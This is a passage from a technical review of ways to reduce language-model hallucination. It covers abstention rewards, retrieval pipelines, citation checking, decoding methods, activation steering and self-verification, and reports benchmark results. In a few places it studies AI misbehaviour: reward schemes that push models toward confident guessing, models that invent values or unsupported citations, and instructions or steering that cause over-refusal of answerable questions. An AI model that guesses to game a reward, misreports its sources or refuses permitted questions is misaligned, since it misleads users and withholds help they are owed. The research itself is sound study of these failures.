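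An explanation is more useful than a bare refusal because the user can supply the missing detail. But this reward does little to discourage ordinary factual guessing, because a wrong answer never loses points. A model that has no idea what the answer is should still guess whenever the question is more likely than not to have an answer.

None of the four methods restores a training signal once a model always refuses an answerable question, because four refusals earn identical scores, apart from any points for format or citations. The methods work by keeping the model from reaching that state, whereas Che and colleagues' fix removes the option to refuse during training.

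### From small models to commercial ones

The main experiments in all these papers used open models with 12 billion parameters or fewer. Abstain-R1 used a single 3B model, RLCR and AWA-RL used 7B models, and the live tests of collapse used two sizes of Qwen2.5. Larger models know more, which changes the risk of collapse. On questions as hard as those in AA-Omniscience, a model with Claude Fable 5.2's 79% accuracy would gain points by answering everything at L = 1, so one condition for collapse would be absent. That condition would return at L = 9, where answering everything would lose points. The risk is therefore greatest for developers who use heavy penalties to train models for fields such as medicine.

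More is public about how commercial models behave than about the rewards used to train them. Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini as evidence that reasoning models tend to hallucinate more than other models. TruthRL has several authors at Meta, but it is an experiment on Meta's already trained Llama 3.1 and doesn't describe how Meta trained that model. In the SimpleQA results described earlier, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini abstain at very different rates, but the results don't show whether a new reward, different fine-tuning data or something else caused the difference.

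## Answering from retrieved documents

Training can't give a model facts that appeared after the training ended or that exist only in a company's own files. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies these facts by fetching documents and placing them in the model's input with the question. The answer then depends on several steps, each of which can go wrong.

### One question, from document to citation

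Suppose a user asks how many food allergens US law requires labels to declare. The question comes from FreshQA, a test of facts that change over time. The answer has been nine since sesame joined the list in 2023. Rashtchian and Juan (2025) of Google note in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* that Wikipedia's article on food allergies has a table of all nine. The table below follows the question through a typical system, with an invented example of what could go wrong at each step.

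| Step | What happens | What can go wrong | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Software cuts documents into short passages | A cut runs through the table of allergens | Too low a count, such as five |
| Indexing | Software stores the passages in searchable form | The index still holds the 2022 article | "Eight", with a genuine citation |
| Search | The system finds the passages closest to the question | It returns text about allergy symptoms | A guess from memory, or "I don't know" |
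| Reranking | A slower model compares each candidate with the question and reorders them | The table comes sixth, and the system keeps five | The same as if search had missed it |
| Building the input | Software places the chosen passages beside the question | The table falls past the length limit, or in the middle of a long input, where models tend to overlook things | The same again |
| Answering | The model writes a reply | It uses the older number it remembers | "Eight", although the input lists nine |
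| Citing | The model attaches sources to its statements | It adds a detail about fines that the article lacks | An unsupported detail with a working link |

A user who gets the answer "eight" can't tell whether the index was out of date, the search missed the table or the model relied on its memory. Someone has to look at the passages the model received. (Out-of-date indexes are a particular danger with statutes, which exist in successive versions.)

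Search usually works in one of two ways. A keyword index records which words each passage contains, so it finds exact names and product codes but can miss a passage that expresses the same idea in different words. An embedding index turns each passage into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. It handles rewording well, but it often returns passages on the right topic that don't contain the answer. Many systems combine the two.

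Some of the other mistakes are easy to prevent. When Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prepared web pages for *Sufficient Context*, they kept tables whole where they could, and when a table was too long, they split it and repeated the column headings on every piece. They also found that increasing the input from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens modestly raised the share of questions answerable from the text, while a further increase to 10,000 made practically no difference.

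### When the passages cannot answer the question

Search systems rank passages by relevance, but a relevant passage may not contain the answer. Rashtchian and Juan give the example of a question asking which famous laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining that a mistyped address or a deleted page can cause a 404 error is highly relevant but does not answer the question, while a passage that places room 404 at CERN, the European physics laboratory, does.

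Joren and colleagues call the second kind of passage sufficient context. A text is sufficient for a question if some plausible answer follows from the information in it. If a text mentions only that Bob's mother was born in New York, it is insufficient for the question of where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient if it adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Similarly, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took the train to Marseille for a weekend, it is sufficient, because the trip indicates that Ali lives in the French Paris.

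Applying the definition does not require knowing the correct answer, so a system can use it while answering a user's question. However, a sufficiency check detects only missing information, and a sufficient text can still be false. The room 404 story, for example, is a legend that Robert Cailliau, who helped develop the web at CERN, has denied.

Joren and colleagues applied the definition at scale by having Gemini 1.5 Pro label question-and-text pairs. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. It labeled the supplied text sufficient for 77% of FreshQA questions but for only about 45% of questions in Musique and HotpotQA, two widely used tests whose questions often require combining several facts. A failure on these tests is therefore often weak evidence of how well the model reads.

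The table shows how five models from 2024 did on the 115 human-labelled examples, of which 63 had sufficient text and 52 did not.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: wrong | Insufficient: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84% | 14% | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 13% | 23% | 15% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 3% | 10% | 37% | 54% |
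| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78% | 18% | 8% | 19% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71% | 25% | 10% | 35% | 56% |

When the text did not contain enough information to answer the question, the models gave wrong answers 15% to 40% of the time instead of abstaining. Gemini 1.5 Pro attempted half of these questions, and four in five of its attempts were wrong. The differences between models are imprecise because the sample is small, and each question shifts a model's rate by about two percentage points.

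Retrieved text can also make a model less likely to abstain. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10% of questions wrongly with no documents and 66% wrongly with insufficient ones. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, since the questions with insufficient text are likely to be harder than average. But the untrained Llama 3.1 8B in the TruthRL experiments showed a milder form of the effect, abstaining about half as often with documents as without them.

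Newer models still have this weakness, though a single instruction removes much of it. *Calling the AI bluff*, a small September 2026 test by Earn Honest Dollar, an online marketplace for AI services, asked 16 models to extract details such as an author or a current price from web pages that lacked them. Each page contained a decoy, such as an old price. The models invented a value 71% of the time, but 20% when told to leave missing fields empty and not to guess. GPT-5.6 Sol invented values on 30 of 36 pages without that instruction and on six with it. The marketplace ran each model only once and chose the pages to trick them, so these rates don't show how often models invent values in ordinary use.

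Abstaining whenever the text is insufficient would lose many correct answers, because on the larger test sets the leading models were still right on 35% to 62% of such questions. Sometimes the model could answer without the text, sometimes the text supplied the one link it lacked, and sometimes a yes-or-no question gave it a 50% chance of guessing correctly. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to predict which answers were wrong, and withheld answers whose predicted risk of error was above a chosen level. When the same share of questions was answered, this raised the share of answers that were correct by 2% to 10% compared with using confidence alone. The label didn't help Gemma on Musique because the model was wrong so often.

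They also tried fine-tuning Mistral 7B on 2,000 HotpotQA examples, after replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 whose text was insufficient. Abstentions fell from 9% to 2%, and wrong answers rose from 44% to 57%. This is probably because about 1,100 of the examples had insufficient text, so some 700 still paired such text with a definite answer. As in Becker and colleagues' experiment with refusals, there were too few examples of abstaining to outweigh the examples of guessing.

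### Searching more than once

If the information exists somewhere, finding it is better than abstaining. A system can rewrite a vague question before searching, add a date to exclude old material, or split a compound question into parts. One method, HyDE, has a model write an imaginary answer and then searches for real passages that resemble it.

All of these still fail when the right search depends on what an earlier search found. For example, the FRAMES test includes this question: of the two most watched television season finales as of June 2024, which ran longer, and by how much? A single search may turn up the viewing figures, which identify the finales of *M\*A\*S\*H* and *Cheers*, but finding their running times requires a second search that uses those titles.

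A search agent issues several queries and reads the results of each before deciding what to do next. Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*, describe a Google product that works roughly like this:

1. A planner divides the question into parts and chooses which document collections to search.
2. A rewriter turns each part into short queries, and the system runs them.
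3. A checker compares the question with the passages found and a rough draft of the answer. It lists what is missing, in this case the running times.
4. The rewriter turns that list into new queries, and the system searches again.
5. When the checker finds the context sufficient, a model writes the answer. *M\*A\*S\*H* ran for 150 minutes, about 52 minutes longer than *Cheers*.

The system answered 90.1% of 824 such questions correctly, even when it had to pick the right collection out of four. Google reports accuracy up to 34% higher than with one-shot retrieval on tests of factual questions.

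These are Google's results for its own product, and they measure accuracy, so the other 10% of answers could be errors or abstentions. In Google's example of one-shot failure, the system replies that it found no running times, which is unhelpful but not a hallucination. Some of the agent's advantage may therefore come from answering more questions rather than from hallucinating less. The repeated searches also take extra model calls, and Google compares the speed of its two agent versions only with each other.

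A longer search also gives an early mistake more chances to affect later steps. If the first query identifies the wrong show, every later query can return accurate facts about that show, and the final answer will look well researched. The agent also needs to learn when to give up, and AWA-RL's adjustable reward for abstaining is intended to train this.

### When the model overrides the text

Better search doesn't help when a model already has the right passage but doesn't use it. In the table above, models given enough text to answer still got 3% to 25% of questions wrong. Some of these errors came from failing to combine facts or do arithmetic, but a model can also answer from what it learned in training instead of from the passage.

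In *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems*, a January 2026 survey, Zhao, Liu and colleagues describe a case in which the retrieved text names Donald Trump as the current US president but the model answers Joe Biden. They classify this as an outdated answer and attribute it to the retriever, for which they recommend better queries and fresher sources. But the retrieved text was already current, so spending more on search would not correct the answer.

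One remedy is to train the model on passages that conflict with its memory. Researchers first built such passages as tests. Xie and colleagues, for example, replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, or had a model write a new passage supporting the wrong name. For training, a developer could change "nine allergens" to "seven" in the passage and make "seven" the target answer. A model that answers from memory gets the example wrong, so training pushes it to answer from the passage.

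On its own, this would produce a model that repeats whatever it is given, including irrelevant search results. Yoran and colleagues' Ret-Robust addresses that problem by training on both relevant and irrelevant passages. False passages are harder to handle, because nothing in the text distinguishes a developer's deliberate "seven" from a website's mistake. An operator wants the model to follow the text of the company's own verified documents, but following text from the open web is riskier.

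It is also unclear how many of these errors come from conflicts between the model's stored knowledge and the retrieved text. Lu, Lu and colleagues, in *TPA*, call that explanation incomplete. They divide the probability of each generated token among seven sources, including the retrieved text, stored knowledge, the user's question and the words the model has already written. If a false word follows mainly from the model's own previous sentence, training on conflicting passages may not prevent it.

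### When the citation does not support the sentence

A citation can point to a real source that does not support the statement it is attached to. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) attribute this to poor coordination between the parts of the network that read the input and the parts that recall stored facts. Users are least likely to notice this kind of failure because the link works and the source is on the right subject.

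A single citation at the end of a paragraph makes the problem worse, since it doesn't show which sentences the source covers. Sentence-level attribution fixes this by treating each statement separately:

1. Split the answer into statements that make sense on their own.
2. Link each statement to a particular passage, and not just to a document.
3. Test whether the passage implies the statement. Many systems use a natural language inference model, a classifier trained to judge whether one text follows from another.
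4. Keep the statements that pass, and delete, rewrite or find new evidence for the rest.

Suppose a model answers "US labels must declare nine allergens, and companies that omit one face heavy fines" and links to the Wikipedia article. The answer looks well supported when checked as a whole, but checking each claim separately shows that the article doesn't support the one about fines.

The systems that Zhao and colleagues review differ mainly in the last step. SourceCheckup and WebCiteS flag unsupported statements, CaLM keeps only confirmed ones, and AGREE searches for further evidence. CoTAR works earlier, having the model reason through the evidence and link parts of the answer to specific parts of the sources.

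According to the survey, nobody has compared these methods systematically, so it can't show which works best. It also lists common weaknesses. Many methods check a statement against only one source and so miss contradictions elsewhere. Long documents are often cut short before checking, which can remove the relevant sentence. A language model used as the checker may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answer. Attribution also tests whether an answer is faithful to its source, not whether it is true, so "eight allergens" passes every check if the index holds the 2022 article.

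### How much web search helps

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measures this failure by checking the cited sources. The researchers wrote or collected 950 opening questions, with 250 each in law, research and medicine and 200 in coding. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of commercial legal research tools. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, for three turns per conversation. The instructions require a citation for every factual claim.

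The judge, built around GPT-5-mini, extracts claims from each answer, looks up the cited source and, where possible, reads it in full, including PDFs. A claim counts as hallucinated if the reference is wrong or the source doesn't support the content. One of the paper's examples is a claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The citation is correct, but the SimpleQA paper requires questions whose answers don't change.

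Coding answers rarely have citations, so the judge looks for nonexistent packages, imports and functions, and fails the whole response if it finds one.

The newest models tested with and without search were GPT-5.2, in "thinking" mode, and Claude Opus 4.5. Newer versions have since replaced both. Each cell gives the hallucination rate without web search, followed by the rate with it.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
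|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 33.5% → 35.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% | 74.0% → 48.8% | 32.2% → 15.8% | 53.8% → 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% → 33.0% | 84.0% → 29.6% | 85.6% → 29.2% | 25.7% → 29.0% | 60.0% → 30.2% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. The rate rose in two cases, but both increases are small enough to be due to chance.

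These figures count a true claim with a bad citation as a hallucination, so they are not shares of false statements. A model without search has to cite from memory, which explains much of the 74% to 86% in research and medicine. The average also combines rates per claim in three fields with a rate per response in coding. Two people checked the judge on about 120 research claims. Its decisions matched theirs 97% of the time on references but only 88% of the time on content, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

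Fan and colleagues split the research results by type of failure, and this shows most clearly what search does and doesn't fix.

| Model | Reference wrong or invented | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% → 6.4% | 73.8% → 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% → 7.0% | 83.9% → 29.5% |

Search removed about four fifths of the bad references, but only 30% of GPT-5.2's unsupported claims and 65% of Opus 4.5's. With search on, nearly every remaining hallucination involved a claim that its source did not support. This fits Queen and Zou's later finding that current models rarely invent references. Their retest didn't check for the larger problem of real references that don't support what models attribute to them.

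Part of the explanation is that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. A model that has only a title and perhaps an abstract still tends to supply the details a user wants. Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedia pages and GPT-5.2 more research papers, so the gap between the two models may partly reflect how easily each could open its sources.

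Accuracy also depends on the kind of question. GPT-5 with thinking and web search gets 95% on SimpleQA, where one page usually contains the whole answer. Answers to HalluHard questions contain many specific claims, and each one needs its own support. Mistakes also carry over from turn to turn, because the model sees its earlier answers as part of the conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later, and a new search doesn't help if the model copies the old citation.

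Systems that let the model decide when to search can also miss searches they need. In a separate set of 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked models about obscure but real artworks and papers and about invented ones. When the item was real, the models guessed more often and abstained less often, probably because they had seen traces of it in training. A model is therefore most likely to skip a search it needs when the subject is slightly familiar, so searching every time is safer for specialist questions.

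## Prompts, decoding rules and changes to internal activations

Retrieval changes what information a model has when it answers. Developers can also change how the model turns its input into an answer, without retraining it, by rewording the prompt, altering the rule that picks each word, or adjusting the model's internal activations as it writes.

### What an instruction can change

In the marketplace's test described earlier, telling the models to leave missing fields empty prevented most of the invented values. The web page was in the models' input, so they only had to choose between guessing a missing value and leaving the field empty.

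*A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) warns that telling a model to say "I don't know" when it doesn't know can also make it decline even when the supplied documents contain the answer. An operator should therefore measure both how often the model invents answers to questions about things that don't exist, such as a software vulnerability with a catalog number from 2037, and how often it declines questions that the documents answer.

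Another common instruction is for the model to quote the relevant passage before answering. The quotation then becomes part of the input for every later word, and a simple text search can confirm that it occurs in the document. As with citations, the quotation may still not support the answer.

Operators can also tell a model to question the user's premise. Models often need this instruction because some impossible requests fool nearly all of them. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on 270 coding prompts. Of the prompts, 33 caused at least 16 models to hallucinate, and only ten caused no hallucinations. Stronger models expressed doubt more often, but some reasoning models used up their output limit deliberating and never answered. Telling such a model to look harder for problems might make this happen more often.

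Presenting a passage as somebody's opinion can reduce faithfulness errors, according to *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026). If the prompt attributes the passage to Bob and asks what Bob thinks the capital is, the model has to use the passage, because its training data contain nothing about Bob's views.

*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with six other ways of controlling how models use a supplied text. It tested 11 models, from GPT-2 XL to GPT-4.1, using the best of 12 prompts for each model and dataset. On artificial one-sentence facts, prompting made nearly every model follow a text that contradicted its memory. On real search questions and fact-checking material, the average overall gain from each technique was close to zero. Prompting was still among the most consistent techniques, because it avoided the large losses that others caused on some kinds of text.

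An instruction cannot supply missing knowledge, because it changes the model's input and output probabilities but not the parameters that store facts. If training left no link between Benedict and Hubbard County, telling the model to "be accurate" will not create one. An instruction can make "I don't know" more likely, or help the model produce a stored fact that other wordings fail to elicit. The model still has to estimate whether it can answer correctly, and the negative scores of leading models on Kalai and colleagues' open-rubric tests show how unreliable that estimate can be.

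### How software picks the next word

At each step, the network gives every token a score, called a logit. Software converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = e^(its score ÷ T) ÷ sum of e^(score ÷ T) over all tokens

T is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random, often only from the most probable tokens that together make up, say, 90% of the probability.

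Greedy decoding avoids errors caused by random sampling, but if the model gives a wrong answer 60% of the probability, greedy decoding will produce it every time. Correcting that error requires changing the model's token scores.

### Amplifying the effect of a document

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, gave Meta's LLaMA a document stating that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Asked how many World Cups Argentina had won, it still answered "Two". Their method, context-aware decoding (CAD), runs the model with and without the document at every step and exaggerates the difference:

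new score = (1 + α) × score with document − α × score without document

In terms of probabilities, this is the same as

new probability ∝ p(with) × [ p(with) ÷ p(without) ]^α

At α = 0, this is ordinary decoding. Here is the World Cup question with invented probabilities, only two possible words and α = 1:

| Word | Without document | With document | p(with)² ÷ p(without) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
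| Two | 90% | 60% | 0.36 ÷ 0.90 = 0.4 | 20% |
| Three | 10% | 40% | 0.16 ÷ 0.10 = 1.6 | 80% |

The last column shows each result divided by their total, 2.0. The document had already quadrupled the probability of "Three", but "Two" was still more likely. CAD makes "Three" more likely than "Two", and would do so even at α = 0.5, where "Three" gets 62%.

The formula works the same way whether or not the document is correct. If the model has learned that Paris is the capital of France but a document names Lyon, the same numbers give Lyon a probability of 80%.

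In the 2023 results for context-aware decoding (CAD), LLaMA 30B answered questions using documents in which a name had been deliberately swapped. It gave the name in the document 38% of the time with CAD and 10% without it. With unaltered documents, CAD raised the model's accuracy from 24% to 34%. CAD also raised an automatic factuality score for its news summaries from 77 to 88.

*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite on later models. The paper tested CAD with α = 1 on four base models released in 2023 and 2024, along with AdaCAD, which adjusts α at each step to how much the two sets of probabilities differ, and its own method, ARR. ARR amplifies the document's influence only when it makes the model more confident, and otherwise moves the probabilities back towards the model's memory. The table shows the average percentage of exactly correct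 answers on five tests.

| Model | Greedy decoding | CAD | AdaCAD | ARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 35.4 | 13.2 | 32.1 | 40.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 36.6 | 16.4 | 34.6 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.0 | 13.4 | 41.5 | 44.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 42.2 | 28.0 | 42.3 | 42.3 |

Not all of CAD's losses are hallucinations. When asked which country has the most pyramids, Llama 3 copied a long sentence about Sudan, which is correct but does not match the reference answer exactly. Qwen cut "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander", and Mistral sometimes produced rows of underscores. CAD amplifies small differences in the scores for every token, including the one that ends the answer, so it can distort a text's length and fluency as well as its facts.

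These models also needed CAD less, because greedy decoding already gave the correct answer 60% to 91% of the time when their memory was wrong and the document was right. They did worse when their memory was right and the document was wrong, giving the correct answer at most 5% of the time with greedy decoding and less than 1% with CAD. ARR raised this to between 16% and 33%.

CAD can turn a correct answer into a wrong one even when the document supports the correct answer. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model produced the correct answer, Michael Gambon, both without a document and with one that named him. With CAD, it produced Richard Harris, the first actor. In their experiments on Llama 3.1 and Ministral 3, it was usually enough to choose one of the two sets of scores at each step instead of mixing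 them.

### Contrasting late and early layers

DoLa, short for decoding by contrasting layers, needs no document. A network processes text in a series of layers, and software can convert the activations at any layer into next-word probabilities. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, give the example of the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" has a similar probability at every layer, while "Olympia", the right answer, becomes more probable in the later ones. DoLa favors words whose probability has grown:

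new score = log q(late) − log q(early)

- q(late) is the word's probability at the final layer.
- q(early) is its probability at an earlier layer. At each step, DoLa uses the candidate layer whose predictions differ most from the final ones.
- DoLa excludes words with less than a tenth of the top word's final probability. Otherwise a nonsense word that rose from one in a billion to one in a million could win.

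The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. The table shows percentage scores for the original LLaMA models with and without DoLa. In the multiple-choice version, a model gets credit for a question only if it ranks the best answer first.

| Model | Truthful and informative | Truthful | Declined | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 26.9 → 40.8 | 30.4 → 42.1 | 2.9 → 0.6 | 25.6 → 32.2 |
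| 13B | 32.4 → 44.6 | 38.8 → 48.8 | 6.7 → 2.1 | 28.3 → 28.9 |
| 33B | 31.7 → 49.1 | 62.5 → 56.4 | 38.1 → 8.2 | 31.7 → 30.5 |
| 65B | 34.8 → 49.2 | 50.2 → 54.3 | 19.1 → 4.8 | 30.8 → 31.1 |

The first column shows gains of 12 to 17 points, but the other columns are less encouraging. TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, and much of the larger models' improvement came from declining less often. With DoLa, the 33B model's share of false answers rose from 37.5% to 43.6%. On the multiple-choice version, the smallest model gained almost seven points, while the three larger ones hardly changed.

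Later work has mostly refined the choice of layer. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) used attention patterns to select the layer and matched or beat DoLa on TruthfulQA and on FACTOR, another factuality test, but left free-form answers to future work. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) found that contrastive methods do not reduce invented objects in models that describe images, and that the reported gains came from other changes in decoding behavior. The paper recommends comparing any such method with plain greedy decoding, which would be a sensible check for text models too.

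### Finding and using a "truthful" direction

A linear probe multiplies each of a model's activations by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, for example that a statement is true. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used probes to decide where to intervene:

1. Give LLaMA 7B questions from TruthfulQA with true and false answers, and record the output of every attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer.
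2. Train one probe per head to separate true answers from false ones. Many heads did no better than chance, but the best reached 83%.
3. Keep the 48 best heads. For each, find the direction from its average activation on false answers to its average on true ones.
4. While the model writes, shift each of these heads in that direction before every token:

new output = old output + α × s × d

Here d is the direction, s is the standard deviation of the activations along it, and α sets the strength, which was 15 in the main experiment.

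The best probe was about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the model contains information it fails to use. The gap probably overstates how much information goes unused, because a probe choosing between "true" and "false" would be right half the time by guessing, while a model writing an answer can be wrong in many ways.

The intervention raised LLaMA 7B's score for truthful and informative answers from 30.5% to 43.5%. Adding example questions and answers to the prompt instead raised it to 49.5%, and combining the two raised it to 51.4%. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, improved more with the intervention, from 32.5% to 65.1%. The same directions also helped on other tests, though less. On Natural Questions, where the model only had to rank the right answer above a false one, accuracy rose from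 46.6% to 51.3%.

The intervention had side effects. In Vicuna, another model based on LLaMA, it raised the share of truthful answers from 56% to 89% but lowered the share of informative answers from about 93% to 84%. Vicuna also became worse at predicting ordinary web text, and the typical probability it gave the actual next token fell by about half. When *IDEEA* (2026) applied the method to Llama 2 7B, 31% of all answers became refusals, probably because "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so the average direction points partly towards refusing. IDEEA's own method mostly avoided the problem by choosing a direction to suit each input.

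Other interventions have similar drawbacks. In Hagström and colleagues' comparison, suppressing the attention heads that rely on memory made models follow contradictory documents more often, but irrelevant documents also distracted them more. The effects also vary between models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) added a "refusal" direction to three model families, which made them decline questions they would otherwise have answered. The effect was large in Llama, moderate in Qwen and smaller in Gemma.

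### How a familiar name can suppress a refusal

Making a model refuse more often is useful only if it refuses questions it can't answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for an internal signal that separates these questions from the rest. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They asked Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and called a name "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong. One feature responded mainly to known names of all four kinds, and another to unknown ones, including misspellings such as "Michael Joordan".

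Amplifying the "unknown" feature made the 2-billion-parameter Gemma decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, but the model also declined a question about a well-known basketball player. Amplifying the "known" feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The "unknown" feature seems to work partly by reducing how much later attention heads attend to the name when they retrieve facts about it. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

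Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Claude declines to answer by default, because a circuit that leads it to reply that it has insufficient information is active unless suppressed. Features that represent a known name suppress this circuit, so Claude answers a question about Michael Jordan but declines one about Michael Batkin, an unknown person. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, Claude replied that Batkin plays chess.

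The same thing can happen without interference, because a model can recognize a name without having learned the fact that the user wants. Suppose someone asks for the title of a paper by a scientist whose name appeared often in the training data, but whose publications the model has not learned. The familiar name suppresses the refusal, and the model produces the most plausible title, perhaps a famous paper from the same field. This would explain why the models in Fan and colleagues' tests guessed more often about obscure real artworks and papers than about invented ones.

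This finding may not explain every hallucination. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that a prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours to analyze. The finding also does not lead directly to a remedy, since strengthening the default refusal everywhere would also block answers about Michael Jordan. A system would have to detect when a name is familiar but the model lacks the relevant fact.

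### Probes on unfamiliar tasks

Probes can do well on the kind of question they were trained on. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports at least 80% accuracy on every natural-language test for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Predicting an error before the model has written anything is harder. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026), probes that did this had AUROC scores between 0.61 and 0.87 on instruction-tuned models. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

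Probes often become much less accurate on a new task. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that they generally fail to transfer between tasks, even with a larger model. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama 3.3 70B scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on but failed to detect flattery, and one scored 0.28 on unfamiliar data, well below chance. Negation can also cause probes to mislabel statements. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes were trained on simple affirmative statements. Those that read early layers labeled true negated statements false and false ones true, while those on middle layers largely avoided this mistake.

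Training on more varied data helps. A probe trained on all the researchers' datasets together did well on every one, so the 70B model does contain a more general signal. But a developer cannot assume that a probe will detect a kind of error missing from its training data, and a steering direction derived from the same data may have the same limitation. The same caution applies to probes used as training rewards, as in Goodfire's experiment.

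Most users of commercial models can't try these methods. Tao and Agrawal could not run CAD on GPT-5.2 because OpenAI does not expose the necessary token scores, and steering requires access to the model's activations. Developers have access to both. CAD runs the model twice for every token, but inference-time intervention adds almost no computation, and a developer can build its fixed shift into the model before release.

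## Checking and correcting a draft before it is shown

Checking a finished draft works even with models whose internals are closed to users, and most systems check each claim in the draft separately.

### A biography with one wrong date

Suppose a model writes this short biography: "Mehr Chand Mahajan was an Indian judge and politician. He became Chief Justice of India in 1954. He died on 5 December 1984." Mahajan actually died on 11 December 1967. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made this error, even after a web search, in an experiment reported in *CounterRefine* (Huang and Deng, 2026). A typical repair loop has five steps after the draft, and each can introduce a new error.

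1. Split the draft into atomic claims and replace pronouns with names, as in "Mehr Chand Mahajan died on 5 December 1984". If the software misses a claim, nothing later checks it. If it leaves "He died", a search has no name to look for.
2. Gather evidence for each claim. A search may find another Mahajan's obituary, or a page that repeats the wrong date.
3. Compare the claim with the evidence. A page may give the date of a different event, such as Mahajan's retirement from the court.
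4. Keep, correct or delete the claim. Deleting everything without evidence removes true claims that the search missed, while keeping it all leaves inventions in place.
5. Rewrite the text. The model may alter a sentence that was right, or correct the date but not a later remark about his age at death.

The loop also cannot add facts that the draft left out, such as Mahajan's time as prime minister of Jammu and Kashmir, because it checks only what the draft says.

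### Answering questions without seeing the draft

The evidence can come from the model's own memory. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023), a model drafts an answer, writes questions to test it, answers them and revises the draft. In the versions that performed better, the model answers the questions in new prompts that do not contain the draft.

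Keeping the draft out of the input during the check matters because a model predicts each word from all the text in its input. If the draft gives 1984 as the year of Mahajan's death, "1984" becomes a more likely answer to "When did Mahajan die?", and the check tends to repeat the error. A question that includes the doubtful fact can have the same effect. Questions such as "Did Mahajan die in 1984?" worked less well than open ones, and in the researchers' examples ChatGPT tended to agree with the suggested fact whether or not it was right.

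ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York City, but correctly answered Chicago when asked separately where she was born. On similar lists, only about 17% of the names LLaMA 65B produced were right, but it answered about 70% of the separate questions correctly.

The table shows LLaMA 65B's results on biographies. The last two columns are approximate, calculated from the averages in the other two.

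| Method | Share of claims supported | Claims per biography | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Questions answered with the draft in view | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Each question answered separately | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Same, plus an explicit comparison with the draft | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

The full Chain-of-Verification method halved the unsupported claims and removed few of the supported ones. However, these results are for a 2023 base model, and a search-based system from the same period still did better on very rare facts. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that the method can also confirm a model's errors. For example, a model that has learned the wrong year may give it in both the draft and the check.

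### Searching for evidence, then editing

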